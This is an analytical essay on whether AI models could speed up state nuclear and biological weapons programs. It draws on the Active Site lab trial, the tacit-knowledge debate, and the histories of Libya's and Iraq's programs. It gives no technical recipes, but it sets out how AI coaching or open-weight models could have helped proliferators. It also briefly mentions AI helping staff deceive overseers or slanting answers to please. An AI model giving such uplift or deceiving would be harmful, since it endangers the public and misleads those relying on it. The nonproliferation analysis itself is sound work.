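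*DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (The Context, 2026) reports that the students who were already the strongest gained most, whereas in customer support the weakest workers did. One possible reason is that a support worker can copy a good reply without understanding it, but a student has to follow an explanation and notice what is still unclear. If so, using AI to teach would widen the gap between a program's good and poor technicians, while using it to issue instructions would narrow that gap.

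University studies of AI tutoring conflict. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered students' grades. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, ran an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. Some had only a textbook, some had to read on their own before using the tutor, and some could use it freely. Tutoring improved learning and did not make students read less.

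The results may conflict partly because students differ in whether they keep making an effort. Those in the experiment had a reason to learn the material, but students in an ordinary course can use a tutor to finish assignments without learning much. Similarly, a workshop technician who follows a model's instructions step by step could finish a job without getting any better at the work. That does little harm while the model is available and correct, but it matters when a fault appears that the model fails to identify.

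*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of research on AI and biological threats, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell culture task and found none, but nearly all their participants were beginners. State weapons programs employ trained engineers, whom the Active Site trial did not include. These engineers would probably use a model better than the undergraduates did, but they would also need it less for the basics.

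### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers also disagree about how much of an obstacle tacit knowledge was to begin with. Their debate is mainly about biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that making such weapons requires tacit knowledge. In a version RAND published in December 2025 under almost the same title, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They warn that faith in tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security.

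One success proves that such a thing is possible, but we cannot tell from it how many others tried and failed. The Active Site trial is better evidence for part of their argument. Its organizers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group learned it in eight weeks with no teacher and no language model.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programs, thinks the barrier persists. The Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* introduces her as a leading voice on how organizational problems and missing tacit knowledge have hindered both states and terrorists. In the article *Bio hazards*, she argues that people who need an AI model's help will not know when its advice is bad. The Active Site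 participants who went into the laboratory with the wrong materials illustrate her point. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, says in the same article that the models often gave wrong answers that looked plausible.

Her argument weakens somewhat as models make fewer mistakes. It still mostly holds where a model has little training data, as in secret work, and where users cannot easily check an answer.

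*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a program must also connect its stages and maintain a working organization. The Soviet Union took five years to produce anthrax at a second site, even though it already had one production site. The Active Site trial did not test this kind of work, because participants did each task separately and the organizers supplied the laboratory.

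The two sides are partly discussing different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio essay from October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak object to treating all laboratory know-how as a single barrier. They write that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while expert judgment takes years. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, emphasizes muscle memory and the memory of how things should look or feel, and argues that people acquire these from hands-on mentors. The trial supports Jia and colleagues on basic techniques, since so many people learned one without a mentor. Jia and colleagues largely agree with Ouagrham-Gormley about expert judgment.

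Researchers still disagree about whether a dangerous project needs expert judgment at all. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. Nuclear weapons have no comparably simple route because they require fissile material, so even if Brent and McKelvey are right about biology, their conclusion does not directly apply to nuclear weapons. Some of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument may not apply either. Living organisms behave less predictably than metals and machines, so manual nuclear work may be easier to standardize.

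### What a model can coach

Jia and colleagues rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. The table below uses their ranking and adds a judgment, based on the trials, about what a model can coach and what people still have to practice.

| Skill | Time to learn in a biology laboratory | What a model can coach | What still needs practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | The steps, and visible mistakes | Handling the actual tools |
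| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Sequence, timing and preparation | Working at full speed without slips |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months | Matching symptoms to documented faults | Noticing the symptoms in the first place |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment | Months to years | Which changes to try first | Repeated runs on that equipment |
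| Diagnosing failures nobody has documented | Years | Possible causes and ways to check them | Judging which explanation to trust |

Text is enough for much of the planning and for faults that a technician can describe. The Active Site participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for growing cells, which is a well-documented procedure. Spoken advice should help when a technician's hands are busy, though the trial did not measure its effect separately. A camera could catch errors that beginners do not notice and so do not mention. The popularity of YouTube in both groups suggests that people learn manual work better by watching it, so a model that shows a movement may teach more than one that describes it.

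Somatic skill, the physical part of a craft, still takes practice. Practicing with common tools ruins little more than some material. Practice becomes a serious obstacle when the machine is rare or needed by several teams, or when a mistake would waste nuclear material that the program cannot soon replace.

Coaching could be more valuable where machines are scarce than it was at Active Site, where people could easily try again. The people who grew cells with a model's help needed fewer attempts, and a similar reduction on a scarce machine might save weeks. But scarcity also gives technicians fewer chances to turn advice into skill or to discover that the advice was wrong. If a program has only one critical machine, a model can prepare its technicians thoroughly, but they will still have to take turns learning the last part of the job on it.

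## Libya, 1970 to 2003: equipment without people to use it

Libya tried for more than thirty years to get nuclear weapons and spent a great deal of oil money on the effort, but it never enriched any uranium. When it gave up in 2003, much of the equipment it had bought was still in boxes. Its most obvious shortage was skilled people, so it looks like the failed program that an AI acting as a coach or expert could have helped most.

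### Early attempts to buy help

Muammar Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969. *Nuclear Revival in North Africa?* (Taha, 2021) recounts that from 1970 Libyan officials tried to buy a finished weapon from China, the Soviet Union, India, Pakistan, France and Argentina. When that failed, they looked for training and technology. In 1978 India agreed to train Libyan students and scientists in return for oil. According to a paper from the Italian institute IAI, Libya then claimed that the agreement also covered help toward a nuclear capability. India refused, and it did not change its mind when Libya cut off the oil.

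The Soviet Union was more willing to help, but only with civilian technology, and it first made Libya ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It supplied a research reactor that started up in 1981 at Tajura, near Tripoli. Taha reports that about 750 Libyans worked there in 1984, and that American intelligence thought they still depended heavily on some 200 Soviet specialists. Talks about two Soviet power reactors failed. A Belgian firm might have taken over the contract, but the United States pressed Belgium to refuse, and Libya lost a project that would have given many engineers practical experience.

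Libya also sent students abroad. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a group of 200 who studied in the United States until early 1983, when the American government barred Libyans from training in nuclear science. In *The Libyan Nuclear Program* (1985), CIA analysts listed poor leadership, a lack of coherent planning and too few trained people among the program's failings. They thought Libya was highly unlikely to be able to build a weapon within ten years.

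Secret work on enrichment had begun by then. In the early 1980s a foreign expert came to help Libyan technicians develop a gas centrifuge. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the expert left in 1992, and Libya said the group never produced a working machine.

### The purchases

In January 1984 A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose secret network later supplied Libya, offered to sell the country centrifuge technology. A senior Libyan official turned him down because Libya lacked the people and industry to use it. Five years later Libya went back to Khan. It received some drawings and parts in January 1991, but officials thought the information was worth less than they had paid. UN sanctions halted the deal in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

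Libya revived the program in 1995 and bought on a larger scale. The table uses the IAEA's figures to compare what Libya wanted with what it got.

| What Libya wanted | What arrived | What Libya had done with it by December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| A plant to process uranium concentrate, ordered in 1984 | Most of the plant, without instructions for assembly or operation | Stored it until 1998, then assembled and tested it without uranium |
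| Centrifuges of an older type | 20 complete machines and most of the parts for 200 more, from 1997 | Tested single machines, but completed no group of linked machines |
| 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type | Two complete machines in 2000, and from December 2002 many parts, but none of the rotating ones | Left the parts in their boxes |
| 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the material that centrifuges enrich | About 2 tonnes | Did not use it |
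| Help with the weapon itself | Design and manufacturing documents, in late 2001 or early 2002 | By its own account, did not study them |

In late 2000 Libya began linking 92 older centrifuges into three small groups. It had not completed any of the groups by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. By then it had already ordered thousands of centrifuges of a type it had never run.

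Parts of this history are uncertain. Libya kept few records and did not tell the IAEA about its early dealings with Khan until members of his network had revealed them. The 2008 account puts the first successful test of a single centrifuge in October 2000, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) mentions only two successful tests, both in 2002.

Libya announced on December 19, 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program, after talks with the United States and Britain. Two months earlier, authorities had seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. By March 2004 all the centrifuges and related equipment had left for the United States. A 2005 US government report, which Hymans quotes, concluded that Libya had been unable to take the things it bought and "put them together and make them work."

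Libya did have instructions for the centrifuges. It gave inspectors two compact disks with drawings of both types, along with manuals for assembling and testing them. Foreign experts had trained Libyans in general skills such as welding and quality control, but Libya said nobody had given them hands-on training in assembling or running a centrifuge. According to the IAEA's August 2004 follow-up report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, four Libyan students went abroad in the 1980s for a year-long chemistry course but attended only three months of it.

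### Why Libya could not use what it bought

The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularized the term "absorptive capacity", meaning a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, in a 1990 study of why some firms profit from other people's research and others do not. They argued that this ability depends largely on what a firm's people already know, because they need related knowledge to recognize a useful idea and apply it. It also depends on whether knowledge reaches the people in the firm who need it, so an organization can employ able people and still absorb little.

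The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found both weaknesses in Libya. Her book *Unclear Physics* (2016), which she summarizes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), draws on archives and fieldwork. She argues that dictators who rule through personal loyalty weaken state institutions to keep power in their own hands. This helps them survive but leaves the state unable to plan, carry out or review a complicated project. Gaddafi went further than Saddam Hussein, dismantling most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s. He wanted a "stateless state," according to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a Stanford University summary of her research.

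The problems she describes are often mundane. Libyan scientists frequently did not come to work, and the regime had so few that it could not simply dismiss them. It hired many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977 during a conflict between Egypt and Libya and apparently won better conditions. Telephones and photocopiers did not work. Equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Sand clogged the pipes that cooled the Soviet reactor. Technicians left some equipment in its packaging because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it.

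The IAEA's findings support her account of the organization. Libya reorganized the bodies in charge of the program several times between 1986 and 2003, and blamed these changes for the loss of administrative records. The authorities said the nuclear and missile organizations had no institutional contact. Even simple work was slow. In 2004, Libya needed several months to rearrange 6,367 drums of uranium concentrate so that inspectors could count them, partly because it lacked the necessary equipment.

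Sanctions and a lack of political interest may also explain the failure. Sanctions interrupted the program in 1992, but the centrifuge team had already worked for about a decade without success. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004) rates what Libya acquired despite sanctions more highly, but also concludes that a weapon was years away.

Political interest is harder to assess. According to the VCDNP's summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, she believes Libya and Iraq both failed mainly because neither leader made the weapons program his top priority. Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges suggests real interest. But Libya said it never checked whether its weapon documents were credible, which surprised the IAEA given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment.

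### Does foreign help speed up a program?

Other countries received foreign help and did build the bomb. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied the effect of such help statistically. He defined sensitive assistance as help with designing or building a weapon, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He excluded ordinary civilian cooperation, such as the Soviet reactor at Tajura. He applied a hazard model to cases from 1951 to 2000 to estimate the chance that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year.

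Kroenig found that countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to get the bomb than countries that did not, after he accounted for differences in industry and security threats. He argues that help lets a country skip some design work, learn from experienced foreign scientists, save money and attract less attention.

Montgomery, who expects AI to have a small effect, argues in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that foreign assistance can lengthen rather than shorten a country's work on a bomb. Imported designs and machines arrive without the tacit knowledge that made them work elsewhere, and badly run states are poor at developing it themselves. Libya fits his argument well. Braut-Hegghammer, writing in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, describes its program as a series of initiatives that collapsed. Each purchase gave officials something to show for their money,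 and may have made it easier to put off training people.

Neither side has much data. Only seven countries acquired their first nuclear weapon between 1951 and 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance, so reclassifying one or two cases could change the result. Assistance will also look more effective than it is if suppliers prefer capable partners, or if only countries determined to get a bomb ask for help. The opposite bias is possible too, because countries that can manage alone have less reason to ask.

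Kroenig and Montgomery may both be right, since they compare different things. Help may make a weak program more likely to succeed, but that program may still take longer than a strong one that needed no help. Absorptive capacity could also explain why the same kind of help has different effects. China already had trained physicists and a capable organizer when Soviet help arrived, while Libya had to hire foreigners even to staff its research.

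AI assistance includes no equipment or nuclear material, which are the most valuable part of many foreign transfers. But a model can answer questions and teach, which a shipment of parts cannot, so it can raise a program's absorptive capacity as well as draw on it. For a program whose engineers are already making progress, this should produce the acceleration that Kroenig found. In a program like Libya's, managers might treat the model as one more purchase and use it as an excuse not to train anybody. Even then, it would probably do the program less harm than the centrifuge order did, because a model costs little and would not take years to arrive.

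### Libya with a 2026 model

A model could have helped troubleshoot many of the everyday failures that Braut-Hegghammer describes, because problems like sand in cooling water and unsteady voltage are common in industry and have well-documented solutions. But someone would still have had to report the fault, order a part and install it, and Libya struggled with all three. The centrifuge team of the 1980s would have been harder to help, since it had a human expert on site for about a decade and still produced nothing that worked.

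Coaching would have addressed a clearer gap. Libya had manuals for machines that nobody had taught its engineers to assemble, and a model could have turned those manuals into lessons and answered questions. It could also have replaced some of the teaching that Libyan students lost in 1983. If the model were open-weight, a foreign government couldn't withdraw it as it can withdraw university places, because anyone can download the model's files and run them without the developer's supervision. But the trials of AI coaching suggest that technicians would still have needed long practice, and a model couldn't have taught people who didn't turn up.

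An AI model acting as an expert could have made Libya somewhat less dependent on its suppliers. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapons plant that Khan apparently promised, and thinks the supplier would have used the country's need for the necessary skills as leverage. He notes that Gaddafi also bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Officials could also have used a model in 1991 to identify what was missing from the documents they were paying for, although it would have lacked whatever Khan's engineers had learned but never written down.

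Libya's leaders already had some good advice and did not act on it. The country was ordering thousands of centrifuges without a way to make the uranium compound they needed. An AI model used for planning would have identified this problem immediately, but Libya's own scientists had noticed it too. In 1995 they asked for equipment to make the compound, and the government never acquired any. Similarly, the official who rejected Khan's offer in 1984 had understood the shortage of people.

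AI could have helped most after 1995. One person led the program from then until the end, money was available, and from 1997 the engineers had complete machines to work on. Kemp found that small teams had developed centrifuges elsewhere, so Libya may not have needed many people, and it had hundreds at Tajura. The program could have chosen ten engineers who reliably came to work, given them an AI tutor, and had them follow a plan that the model kept up to date. By Libya's own dates, its engineers took about three years to get a single centrifuge through a successful test. Good coaching might have saved one or two of those years, and the small groups of linked machines might have been running before 2002.

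This optimistic guess assumes that Gaddafi's state would not have interfered with the ten engineers and would have kept their electricity on. Even then, the main limit would soon have been supplies from abroad. Libya had only a tenth of the uranium hexafluoride it had asked for and could not make more. It had no rotating parts for the 10,000 advanced machines. A precision workshop that might have supported domestic production arrived only in late 2001, and a small team would have had to learn to use it while Khan's network was collapsing.

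Libya's industry would have been the next obstacle. After visiting institutes, universities and military workshops, the IAEA concluded that Libya's capabilities were not suited to designing or making weapon components. An AI model could have helped the few specialists interpret the weapon documents, but without fissile material this would not have brought Libya closer to having a bomb.

An AI model might also have changed the politics, because a few working centrifuges in the late 1990s could have held Gaddafi's interest and strengthened the officials who wanted to continue. But Libya had offered to discuss the program with the United States during that decade, and it had a great deal to gain from the lifting of sanctions on its oil industry. When Braut-Hegghammer interviewed officials in 2005 and 2006, the program's last director and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both said that Libya had been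 about five years from being able to build a weapon. She considers that estimate clearly unrealistic, and both men had reason to exaggerate what Libya had given up. But if Gaddafi believed something similar in 2003, he surrendered a program he thought was close to success, and a better program might not have changed his mind.

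## Iraq, 1981 to 1991: a program damaged by its managers

Iraq had much of what Libya lacked. Its nuclear program employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), an account of the inspections that followed the 1991 Gulf War. Mahdi Obeidi, who led the team working on gas centrifuges, had studied in Colorado and earned a doctorate in Wales. The program had plenty of explicit knowledge too. In *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate counted 1,572 technical reports written by the program's staff. Yet as far as inspectors could tell, Iraq produced no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material in ten years.

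Historians agree that Iraq managed the program badly, but they disagree about whether bad management had ruined it by 1991 or only delayed it. AI assistance could have changed much more if the program was only delayed.

### The promise of 1985

Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, describes Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons before 1981 as "both directionless and disorganized." Saddam Hussein had made things worse by dismissing and jailing officials and scientists. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear scientist, was under house arrest for objecting to a colleague's jailing. In June 1981 Israel destroyed the Osiraq reactor, which Iraq had bought from France, and Saddam released Jafar and put him back in charge.

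Participants disagree about whether Iraq's weapons program existed before the Israeli strike. Jafar writes in his memoir that it began with the strike, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). Obeidi recalls that everyone involved saw the French reactor as the beginning of a bomb program, according to Musings on Iraq's *Review Mahdi Obeidi and Kurt Pitzer, The Bomb In My Garden* (2026). Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, agrees with Jafar but adds that the strike forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

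That route was uranium enrichment, mainly by electromagnetic separation, a method older than the centrifuge. Hymans says the work went well for a while because the raid had stirred the scientists' national pride and they were determined to succeed.

In 1985, according to Braut-Hegghammer, the program's leaders promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. Three of the program's scientists, Dhafir Selbi, Zuhair Al-Chalabi and Imad Khadduri, describe a bolder promise in their joint memoir. As Musings on Iraq's *Review Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* (2024) recounts, one director promised a bomb by 1990 without consulting his colleagues, who were shocked because their work was still theoretical. In both accounts, the first unrealistic deadline came from the scientists' side, before Saddam's son-in-law took over the program.

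To meet the deadline, the program put massive resources into electromagnetic separation and neglected other methods. In April 1987 Jafar gave Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission a progress report that was far more detailed than usual. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) describes him as nervous. Pilot trials still did not give reliable results, the other methods had made little progress, and the program was going to miss the deadline. The first commissioner to respond asked whether Saddam would hear about this, but nobody told Saddam. The discussion went on for hours, and senior participants later called it the most stressful meeting of the weapons program.

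Jafar knew what was wrong and explained it in detail to his colleagues, so the information got as far as the level just below Saddam. Braut-Hegghammer argues that scientists could get away with not telling Saddam because the state institutions he had weakened could not check their claims. Saddam knew he was hearing only part of the story and imposed extra controls on his scientists, with mixed results.

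### Kamel takes over

When the scientists could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, which was run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a strategic blunder, because Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the nuclear weapons program. Hymans places Kamel's power grab in the mid-1980s. *You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Hymans's book, dates the disorder from May 1987, the month after Jafar's report.

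As Hymans tells it, Kamel set deadlines that broke machines and wore people out. He made scientists compete with one another, so they had to repeat work that others had already finished. When progress seemed to stall, he demanded drastic technical changes that made much of the earlier work useless.

The largest change was the turn to centrifuges. Hibbs says that Kamel abruptly dropped electromagnetic separation in favor of them. Peake's *The Bomb in My Garden* (2004), a review of Obeidi's memoir for a CIA journal, says instead that Kamel was dissatisfied with a third method, gaseous diffusion, and in 1987 gave Obeidi a separate, secret team to work on centrifuges in parallel. Peake's account fits the 1991 inspections better, because the inspectors' major discovery, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, was the electromagnetic program and its extent, so Iraq had clearly not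 given it up. Pursuing two methods at once can be a sensible precaution if the teams share what they learn, but Kamel had made the teams rivals.

Braut-Hegghammer blames Kamel less. Saddam had created a bloated state full of competing agencies, and the program's scientists were already spending days in meetings where they blamed each other for delays. Kamel was notoriously brutal and threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately delayed the work, but he never carried out the threat. He also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. She thinks the program began to make progress after its restructuring.

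Hymans sees the same purchases as another blunder, because they were so blatant that even inattentive foreign governments began to notice. But Obeidi later learned that Britain had known about many of the purchases and let them continue because it did not yet consider Iraq a threat. Until the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq seems to have gained more from this equipment than it lost by attracting attention.

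### Forty-five days

Hymans illustrates Kamel's methods with a conversation from 1987. Kamel asked Obeidi how long it would take to get a first centrifuge running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid of displeasing Kamel. Kamel gave him 45 days. Obeidi's team rushed to finish, and the rotor, the costly, finely made part that spins, cracked on its first test run.

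Out of fear, Obeidi halved his estimate before giving it to Kamel, who then cut it to about an eighth of what he had heard. The final deadline was about a sixteenth of the time Obeidi believed he needed. Kamel had no competing technical analysis, but he had the power to set the deadline, and Obeidi did not dare to dispute it.

The rush probably harmed Iraq's program beyond the loss of one rotor, because engineers who have hurried every step find it harder to tell whether design, workmanship or haste caused a part to break. After an orderly series of tests, they can usually work out the cause.

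Only Obeidi could know what he had privately estimated, so the two-year figure depends on his word. He also had an interest in presenting himself as Kamel's victim. But Peake considers him a more reliable witness than Khidir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist. A former colleague said Hamza's memoir contained many embellishments. David Kay, the former inspector, and several American nuclear specialists found Obeidi's story largely accurate.

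The team recovered and by January 1991, about three and a half years later, had built a prototype centrifuge system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit* (2004). In about a decade, Libya's team had produced nothing that worked. Kamel's bullying was wasteful, but it did not stop the work, and his purchases may have made up for some of the time lost to his deadlines.

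### The crash program of 1990

Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel returned from the front and launched a crash program to build a bomb. Iraq planned to use highly enriched reactor fuel, bought legally in the 1970s and held under IAEA safeguards, instead of waiting for its own enrichment plants. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* describes a plan for one or two weapons, which Iraq could not have finished before 1991.

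That autumn Kamel, who had earlier frightened Obeidi into shading his estimate, falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of acquiring nuclear weapons. Hymans says that the crash program had the same management problems as the rest of the effort and had badly stalled before the war ended.

When the bombing began in January 1991, staff dismantled the program to protect it. After the ceasefire, Saddam ordered them back to work. Peake thinks the period that followed was probably the program's most intense, but it lasted only a few weeks, until Iraq agreed to inspections in April.

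### How close Iraq came

Hymans thinks the program had collapsed from within by the time of the war. Iraq had spent $1 billion over ten years without making any weapons-grade uranium, and Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, called it a "spectacular failure." Braut-Hegghammer concedes that the program was grossly inefficient but believes Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. The Washington Institute likewise thinks Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by then.

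The inspectors' findings support parts of both accounts. In a summary of its work in the 1990s, the IAEA (2003) concluded that Iraq had been "at, or close to, the threshold of success" in producing highly enriched uranium by electromagnetic separation and in making centrifuges and linking them in a pilot group. Iraq had also made major progress on the weapon itself but still had "significant hurdles" to overcome. It could make the uranium compound for electromagnetic separation in industrial quantities, but could make the compound for centrifuges only on a laboratory scale. So the method nearest to production was the older one, electromagnetic separation, which the scientists had chosen before Kamel arrived.

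Davis and Kay estimated in 1992 that the electromagnetic plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. They also valued the whole program at $5 billion to $10 billion, several times Hymans's figure, perhaps partly because their estimate covers equipment and personnel. A higher cost makes the waste look worse, but it also suggests that Iraq had built more of what it needed. Kelley complained about how little material Iraq had produced for the money, but by that measure any factory that a war stops just before it opens is a complete failure.

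Hymans accepts that the equipment was impressive and that a motivated, professional team could probably have used it to build a bomb within a couple of years. But he thinks Iraq no longer had such a team, because years of coercion had left the staff exhausted, cynical and divided. He therefore disagrees with Braut-Hegghammer mainly about the condition of the staff.

The evidence on this point is thinner than that on equipment. In their memoir, Selbi, Al-Chalabi and Khadduri come across as very committed to their work but frustrated by the lack of coordination and Kamel's interference. This supports Hymans on division more than on exhaustion or cynicism. Former participants have a reason to remember themselves as dedicated, but the inspectors also thought highly of the staff. In 1998 the IAEA still counted Iraq's "well-educated, highly experienced personnel" as a considerable resource. The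 IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) reported that less than a third of the centrifuge group remained in its successor company, and that the "core of expertise that existed in 1990" seemed largely to have broken up. Most of the loss of skilled people that inspectors could document therefore came after the war.

Experts also disagree about how close the centrifuge program brought Iraq to a bomb. Obeidi told the Los Angeles Times, "We were so close to getting a bomb." David Albright, another former inspector, replied that Iraq was still many years from operating a centrifuge program, because Obeidi planned 50 machines and would have needed more than 1,000. Obeidi's memoir makes a weaker claim than his interview, that Iraq was close to enriching uranium but still far from having a working bomb or a way to deliver it.

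The IAEA could not completely settle the question because it lacked documents on Iraq's progress in weapon design and centrifuge development and did not know the full extent of foreign help. Braut-Hegghammer's reading seems somewhat stronger on the available evidence. Her mid-1990s date is credible for the electromagnetic route, though it assumes that production would have started fairly smoothly after years of unreliable trials. Hymans could be right that the staff would have failed anyway, but that is harder to support.

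### Would anyone have shown Kamel the schedule?

A planning model could easily have shown that the 45-day deadline was impossible. Given an honest list of the parts, workshop time and tests, it would have produced a schedule of many months and flagged the risk that rushing posed to the most expensive part. But Obeidi already knew that he needed far longer. He had no safe way to tell Kamel, and a printed schedule would not have given him one. Kamel could have dismissed it as an excuse, and since Obeidi was afraid to state his own estimate, he would probably have been afraid to hand over one with worse news.

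Obeidi could still have used the model privately to limit the damage. After receiving the order, he had to decide which tests to skip and which parts to risk. The model might have helped him find something easier to demonstrate after 45 days while the real work continued. Over several years of arbitrary deadlines, this help might have saved the program months.

The outcome might have been different if Kamel had asked the model himself. His threats would not have affected its answers, and he could have changed his mind in private without losing face. But this would have helped only if the model's answers were not slanted to please him and he trusted them over his own belief that the scientists were stalling. The model would also have depended on figures from the teams, who would soon have realized that Kamel was using those figures to judge them.

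Saddam had even more reason to want independent advice, since he knew nothing about nuclear science and could not verify what his scientists told him. In April 1987 he could have learned from a model with access to the program's reports that the scientists would miss their deadline. But Jafar could be candid with the commission because its members had as much to lose as he did. If the scientists had known that Saddam was using a model to read everything they wrote, they would probably have stopped putting bad news in writing, and the commission would have lost its best source of information.

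Learning about the delays sooner might not have helped Saddam either. When he did learn about them, he put Kamel in charge. If a model had been used to inform Saddam sooner, the damage would have started sooner, assuming Hymans is right about Kamel. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the program would have sooner begun the restructuring and foreign purchases that got it moving.

The promise of 1985 was also a failure of authority, because the director made it without asking his colleagues, who could have told him it was unrealistic. He would have had no more reason to ask an AI model than to ask them.

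### Technical delays and foreign help

Other problems came from a lack of knowledge. In 1987 nobody on the commission seems to have known how to make the pilot trials reliable, and telling Saddam the truth would not have fixed them. An AI model would have had much better conditions for troubleshooting in Iraq than in Libya, because Iraq had running equipment, written results and many physicists who could judge a suggestion and try it. Trials of AI coaching do not show how much time this would have saved, because they covered other kinds of work and mostly tested beginners.

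An expert model might also have questioned the decision to concentrate on one method. The program's leaders made that decision themselves, so in this case they could have acted on the advice. A warning in 1985 might have kept centrifuge work going during the two years before Obeidi's team began. But the leaders had promised Saddam a breakthrough within five years, which made it tempting to rely entirely on the method they knew best.

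Teams duplicated each other's work because Kamel wanted them to compete and kept Obeidi's group secret. A model with access to all the teams' reports could have identified work that had already been done. To give it that access, Kamel would have had to lift the same restrictions that kept the scientists from talking to each other.

Foreign help would have been harder for AI to replace. Peake says centrifuges required knowledge and components beyond Iraq's capabilities at the time. Obeidi obtained closely guarded designs, materials and hardware from firms in six countries, and Iraqi engineers went to European universities and companies to learn to operate equipment. An AI model could have done some of the teaching and much of the general advising that Iraq sought from foreign specialists, but it could not have supplied the secret designs or the hardware. Obeidi concluded that secret nuclear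 programs are vulnerable because they "need international complicity."

Saddam forbade the program to seek help abroad, and it did not do so until Kamel broke the rule in the late 1980s. Unlike foreign advisers, an open-weight model running on computers in Baghdad would have given the scientists outside advice from 1981 without breaking the rule or alerting anyone. AI would probably have helped Iraq most in the early and middle 1980s, when Jafar's staff were motivated and had few outsiders to consult.

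### If Iraq was close, and if it was not

If Braut-Hegghammer is right, fairly modest help might have mattered. If Davis and Kay's 18 to 30 months ran from the start of the war, Iraq would have had to cut about a sixth to a quarter from the nine and a half years since the Israeli strike to have enough material for a bomb when the war began. Six years of better troubleshooting before Kamel arrived, and an earlier start on a second method, could plausibly have saved that much time. Iraq would still have needed to finish the weapon, but its designers could have worked on that at the same time.

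The crash program is a special case because Iraq already had the reactor fuel. For a few months, fissile material was no longer such an overwhelming constraint, and the shortage of time, skill and organization mattered more. An expert model would have been more useful to Iraq then than at almost any other point. But the program had about five months before the bombing began, and its manager was already misreporting its progress. The IAEA's "significant hurdles" would have been hard to overcome in that time.

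AI might also have affected when the war began. Selbi and his coauthors think Saddam invaded Kuwait partly because he expected a bomb to protect his conquest. If so, a faster program might have encouraged him to invade sooner, while an accurate estimate of the remaining work might have persuaded him to wait. Waiting would have helped Iraq more than any technical advice, since Braut-Hegghammer estimates that the program needed only a few more years of peace.

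If Hymans is right, AI would have made little difference after about 1987, because it could not have restored the goodwill of people whom Kamel had bullied for years. It could have reduced the number of committed people the program needed, since a few willing scientists with good AI models might have done the calculations and planning of a much larger group. But industrial-scale enrichment also needed operators and technicians who would report faults honestly and repair them carefully, and by Hymans's account they had become afraid to draw attention to themselves.

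## AI advice to bosses who punish bad news

Hussein Kamel's 45-day deadline was an extreme case of a pattern that Hymans sees in most nuclear weapons programs since 1970. Politicians interfere, scientists stop telling them the truth, and decisions get worse. An AI model could give these politicians better information about their own programs. It could also help them interfere, or help their staff deceive them.

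### How interference damages a program

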